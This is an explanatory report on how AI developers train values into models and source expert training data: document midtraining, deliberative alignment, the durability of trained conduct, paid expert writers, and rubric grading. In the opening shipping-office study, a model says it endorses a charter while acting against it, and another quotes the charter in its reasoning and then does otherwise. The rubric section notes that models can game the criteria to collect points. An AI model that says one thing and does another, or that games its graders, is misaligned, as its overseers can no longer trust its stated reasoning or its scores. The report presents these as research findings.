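Baines and colleagues found a more extreme case in an invented shipping office, where a model assigns crews to voyages. They trained it on documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares out work by fixed rules, regardless of cost. They then used SFT only on cases where the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter and cost later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Changing 164 of the 8,192 SFT examples to favour a cheaper crew over the charter's choice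 reduced this to 13 percent. Yet in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. When they used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew.

They also tested whether the documents could teach rules that SFT never demonstrated. The largest model followed two such rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without the documents. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without worked examples. An invented charter may be an unusually hard case, because some of its rules are fairly arbitrary tie-breakers that nobody could work out from the charter's purpose. By contrast, someone who understands why honesty matters can often tell what it requires in a new situation.

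### Deliberative alignment

Li and colleagues used an older method as their baseline, deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2024 and used on the company's o-series reasoning models. A model receives a safety policy along with a request and reasons about which parts of the policy apply before it answers, so nobody has to write the reasoning by hand. A second model filters out poor responses. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and use the remaining responses for SFT, so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason from it. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge model that is given the policy.

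In the tests by Li and colleagues, this baseline reduced harmful choices to 48 percent for Qwen2.5 and 14 percent for Qwen3, well short of the results with documents added. But they copied only the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, so the comparison is weak evidence about the full method. The documents' advantage also shrank with more data. When they increased the number of SFT examples to as many as 80,000, Qwen3 made almost no harmful choices with or without the documents. Deliberative alignment therefore no longer looks like the best use of a small dataset, but Anthropic's advice pipeline still uses its main step, which is to generate answers with written guidance and then train on them without the guidance.

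OpenAI has since used reinforcement learning to train conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. Scores improved on dozens of tests, including tests in fields outside the training data, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This approach doesn't need example answers to copy, but it still depends on good judgement, which must now come from the grader who decides what conduct to reward instead of the writer of the answers.

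### How long the training lasts

Developers often continue to train a model after teaching it values, and even harmless data can have side effects. Training on mathematical traces, for example, weakened models' refusals. De la Fuente and Conmy tested for such effects in two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released. Both versions had trained on conversations about impermanence, one of them after training on the documents. De la Fuente and Conmy gave both more SFT on ordinary requests, with answers that Qwen3 had written. At the worst point, the version without the documents had lost 88 percent of its improvement in conduct, compared with 39 percent for the other. They ran each version only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

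*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining lasts longer. This would explain the difference, because training on documents resembles pretraining more than SFT on conversations does.

The order of training also matters. The conversations about impermanence came from Claude Opus, and training on them made Qwen3 much worse at science questions. De la Fuente and Conmy tried to prevent this by adding about 3,000 of Qwen3's own answers to ordinary requests:

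| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond (science) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers about impermanence | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's answers mixed with Qwen3's own | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers, then Qwen3's own | 71% | 41% |

Mixing in Qwen3's answers to ordinary requests from the start preserved both its ability and its new conduct. Adding them afterwards restored its ability but undid the change in its conduct. The last row comes from a separate run, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little. Mixing in Claude Sonnet's answers to the same requests did not restore the science score.

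The effects of training on documents don't always last either. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that act well and another on the same number about AIs that act badly. The documents also covered why each AI rejected the alternative. Both copies then went through ordinary reasoning training, with no safety training. The first copy still gave better answers on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On tests of agents, both copies scored, on average, about the same as a model not trained on such documents. In some tests, the copy trained on bad conduct even behaved better. The researchers suggest that either kind of document may draw the model's attention to the issue.

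These documents were fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a developer's principles, which might partly explain why the results differed from Anthropic's. The studies also differed in their reinforcement learning. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers in mathematics, programming and similar tasks, which is a harder test of whether a value lasts.

### Paying people to write out moral reasoning

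None of these experiments used reasoning written by people. In *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) argues that AI companies should pay people to write some. The post proposes hiring scholars and moralists from many traditions to write out in detail how they would approach hard questions. They would also hold long conversations in which people with different ethical positions play the assistant. Some of the material would be held out for testing. The writer's reason for using people is that model-written documents are less diverse and have a recognisable style.

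The post suggests a very large dataset, perhaps two gigabytes (roughly 330 million words) or more. At 1,000 finished words per working day, one person would need about 1,300 years to write that much, though recording conversations would be faster. A first experiment could be much smaller. Anthropic's three million tokens of advice come to a little over two million words, which 30 people could write in about four months.

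Such an experiment would need several versions of the training data, with the same dilemmas and the same conclusions in each:

- the conclusions alone;
- the conclusions with the thinkers' own reasoning;
- the conclusions with reasoning written by a model;
- the thinkers' reasoning, rewritten by the model that will train on it;
- the conclusions with unrelated text of the same length.

The last version would show whether extra text of any kind helps, as it did with the boxed answers. The rewritten version would separate the effect of the human reasoning's content from that of its unfamiliar style, which badly hurt models trained on olympiad solutions. The thinkers should write while they are still deciding, because someone who starts from a verdict may only justify it. Conversations could also help, because an opponent who asks why one consideration outweighs another can draw out unstated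 reasons, much as interviewers got surgeons to describe steps they had left out.

A model that perfectly imitates a mixture of thinkers from different traditions might reason like a Kantian about one question and like a utilitarian about the next. Sampling at a low temperature would remove random slips, but also any minority moral view. To handle disagreement between traditions, the researchers could label each example with its tradition or train a separate model for each. They would also have to measure how often two thinkers from the same tradition agree, to estimate how closely a model could be expected to match either of them.

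To test judgement, the researchers should hold out whole kinds of dilemma, not just individual questions. They could also change one detail of a dilemma at a time. If the thinkers say that a promise to a friend matters less when the friend obtained it by lying, then adding the lie should change the model's answer, while changing the friend's name should not. Thinkers who had written none of the training data would mark the answers without knowing which model produced them. Some tests should require the model to act without being asked for its reasons, since the model in the shipping office kept praising the charter after it had stopped following it. The researchers should then repeat all the tests after further harmless training and again after adding a few examples that contradict what the thinkers taught.

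## How laboratories buy and use expert work

AI companies pay people to write for their models, though more often about law or medicine than about moral dilemmas. In 2022, OpenAI paid contractors to write answers that a model was trained to imitate, and to rank the model's own answers. By 2026, many contractors were writing the criteria for grading a model's answers. This change is weak evidence that companies now get more from experts' grading criteria than from their written answers. Companies seldom publish comparisons of the two, and they may buy a kind of data only because their competitors do.

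### Forty contractors and InstructGPT

OpenAI hired 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test to help train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), the contractors came through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. Next, contractors ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with no new human labels, to train the model to write answers that the reward model scored higher.

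The work rarely required specialists. Nearly half of the prompts were requests to write something, such as a story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal.

Raters preferred the final model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and to those of a model trained only on the written answers 73 percent of the time. The second figure is one of the few published measures of what ranking adds to demonstration, but the final model had also had more training and more human data. As in *LIMA*, the raters judged only which answer they liked better.

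### People as editors in DeepSeek-R1

By January 2025, DeepSeek could train a strong reasoning model with very little reasoning written by people. R1-Zero, its model trained without SFT, solved hard problems but wrote text that was difficult to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, *DeepSeek-R1* alternates fine-tuning with reinforcement learning:

1. SFT on thousands of long reasoning traces.
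2. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. Rejection sampling from the resulting model, which produced about 600,000 reasoning examples.
4. SFT on those examples and about 200,000 others, including writing and translation. (DeepSeek also used this dataset to train R1's distilled students.)
5. More reinforcement learning, with added rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

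R1-Zero, not experts, generated the traces in the first step. DeepSeek kept solutions that were correct and readable, and annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this mainly for commercial reasons, since users like reasoning that sounds like someone thinking in the first person. It warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

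Models also took over some of the ranking. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers and kept 66,000 pairs where it clearly preferred one.

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning because they were hard to check. But models now settle research problems that had no expert solution to copy. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a result Gil Kalai discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). This shows that a model can go beyond its examples, but not that it could have done so without first imitating the mathematics in its pretraining text.

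### What open models learn from in 2026

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes an open model with 550 billion parameters, lists the sources of its fine-tuning data by category instead of giving an overall human share. Other models wrote most of the answers:

| Fine-tuning data | Source of the tasks | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, excluding proofs (3.7 million examples) | Existing problem collections | Two DeepSeek models |
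| Competitive programming (3.5 million) | Contest websites | gpt-oss-120b |
| Conversation | Public collections of chatbot prompts | GLM-5 |
| Very long web searches | Data vendors | MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1 |
| Chip design (about 1.2 million) | Mostly written by models | Open-source hardware designs |

Outside chip design, human expertise enters mainly through the problems and the checks. In chip design, the answers are code from public repositories, presumably written mostly by engineers, and models wrote the specifications that the code satisfies.

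Nvidia treated office work the same way. It took professional assignments from AfterQuery, a data vendor, and had a strong model carry them out. Training on those attempts, followed by on-policy distillation, raised the student model's score from 28.9 to 46.7 on GDPval, which tests work such as preparing spreadsheets and reports. When Nvidia skipped a short round of SFT on the teacher's data before the distillation, the score reached only 35.3. Thinking Machines had also started with SFT.

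The Italian model in *EngGPT2* (2026) learned partly from an Nvidia dataset that Qwen and DeepSeek models had generated, including questions and answers based on university-level texts. The knowledge of the people who wrote those texts therefore reached the new model through at least one other model. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and replaces its earlier mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation.

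This evidence doesn't show how much human writing goes into the leading closed models. Nvidia could learn from other companies' open models, but the companies with the strongest models have no stronger model to learn from, so they have more reason to pay experts.

### The market for expert work

Companies pay experts large sums. One of the largest suppliers is Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruitment platform. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) put its valuation at $10 billion and described it as paying doctors, lawyers and others to train AI to perform like human professionals.

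Pay for expert work varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised that rate for civil rights attorneys. But AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026. In its listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials, and asks for a bachelor's degree with a few years' experience, or master's-level study. Hourly rates are also a poor guide to annual earnings. Futurism reports that Mercor suddenly dismissed thousands of workers, then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay.

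The journalist Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of these workers for The Verge. A Chinese version of his article, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a former content marketer called Katya who joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training, and the project stopped two days after she started.

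According to the same article, companies want the lists because models trained on people's ratings had learned to sound clever but were still unreliable, except at programming, where a computer can check whether the code works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to define good work precisely enough to grade it. Mercor tells management consultants on a recruitment page, *Rubrics Evaluator (Professional experience) is no longer accepting applications*, "Your standards and expertise become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against."

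Companies still ask for written answers. Palazzolo, in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?*, quotes OpenAI's request to scores of biology PhDs for a summary of laboratory methods. Such answers are expensive. If each takes three hours at $50 an hour, it costs $150, and $13,000 buys 86.

For more ordinary data, at least one group has published a comparison of human and machine work at equal cost. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that a pair of answers with a person's choice between them costs about $1.30, while a pair that models write and judge costs one or two cents. They trained three small models on the preferred answers and then on the pairs. On general helpfulness, most of the improvement from machine-made data came from the first few hundred dollars' worth. Data with human choices caught up only at $13,000, and did better than the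 best result from machine-made data in two of the three models. On summarising posts, it still had not caught up at $13,000.

Training also made one model worse at first. Qwen2.5-7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 41 percent of the time before training and 20 percent after training on 230 human examples. The model needed about 6,000 examples to recover. A language model judged the comparisons, which may have favored machine-made data. The experiment also used crowdworkers' rates and everyday tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether a lawyer's reasoning is worth $400 an hour.

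### What a rubric passes on

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest felt tight on the stairs this morning, that it has passed, and that he is seeing his doctor next week. A physician could write the ideal reply, which would tell him to call an ambulance now. SFT would then raise the probability of every word in it, and "call an ambulance" would count for hardly more than the greeting. Or the physician could write a rubric, and a language model could use it to mark the chatbot's own replies:

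| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency help now | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains that it could still be a heart attack | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Asks about sweating, breathlessness or pain in the arm or jaw | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| States a diagnosis as certain | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | 8 | −2 |

Reply A is two blunt sentences. Reply B is warm and well organised and asks about his other symptoms, but tells him he has pulled a muscle and should keep his appointment. B may well resemble the physician's own reply more than A does. If two further replies score 5 each, GRPO gives A an advantage of about +1.09, B about −1.63 and the others +0.27. Training on these replies, all written by the chatbot, then makes replies like A more probable and replies like B less probable.

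Unlike the ideal reply, the rubric shows how much each part matters and which mistakes are serious. Training with the rubric also avoids much of the damage that unfamiliar writing can do, because the model learns from text it wrote itself. But a rubric can only reinforce what the model sometimes does already. If the model never asks about the man's other symptoms, that criterion has no effect on training, whereas SFT on the physician's reply could have introduced the question directly.

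A model can also learn to collect points, for example by asking about every symptom in every reply. The physician also has to think of the criteria in advance. If the man mentions recent surgery, the rubric has no line for it, even if a doctor would consider it important. The surgeons who left out most of their decisions when teaching would probably leave some out of a rubric too. Having to say what separates a good answer from a bad one may draw out a few, as the interviewers' questions did.

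Developers also have to decide how to combine the scores. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a reward model that judged answers on each of several principles, but its training used only the overall score. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) instead averages the scores on separate rubrics. Nvidia tracked the model's progress on an internal benchmark, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the change helped.

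### Contractors who use chatbots

Companies that buy answers, rankings or rubrics are paying for human judgement, but they don't always get it. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said colleagues did it "all the time". Another admitted to it and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

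Contractors who use language models are hard to catch. An internal document forbids reviewers to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern instead. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, and work that arrives suspiciously fast. Reviewers who rely on these signs will miss a careful cheat and may wrongly suspect an expert who writes quickly. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, told him that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. But those removals include only the people who were caught, so nobody knows how much of the data sold as human expertise came from a chatbot.

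Text from a chatbot can be good training material, as the success of distillation shows. But a buyer that mistakes it for an expert's work pays $50 an hour for something it could have generated for pennies, and wrongly believes it has an independent opinion. Comparisons between human and synthetic data also become harder to trust, since some of the "human" data may be synthetic.

Careless rating may do less harm than relying on a chatbot. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes picked answers at random, or chose the worst one on purpose. If raters normally choose the better answer 80 percent of the time and make one in ten choices at random, the figure falls only to 77 percent, and combining several raters' choices removes many of the remaining errors. Contractors who consult the same chatbot share its mistakes, so combining their choices doesn't remove them. Their agreement would also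 make their work look unusually good. If they used the chatbot to draft a rubric, the new model would earn points for meeting an older model's criteria for a good answer.
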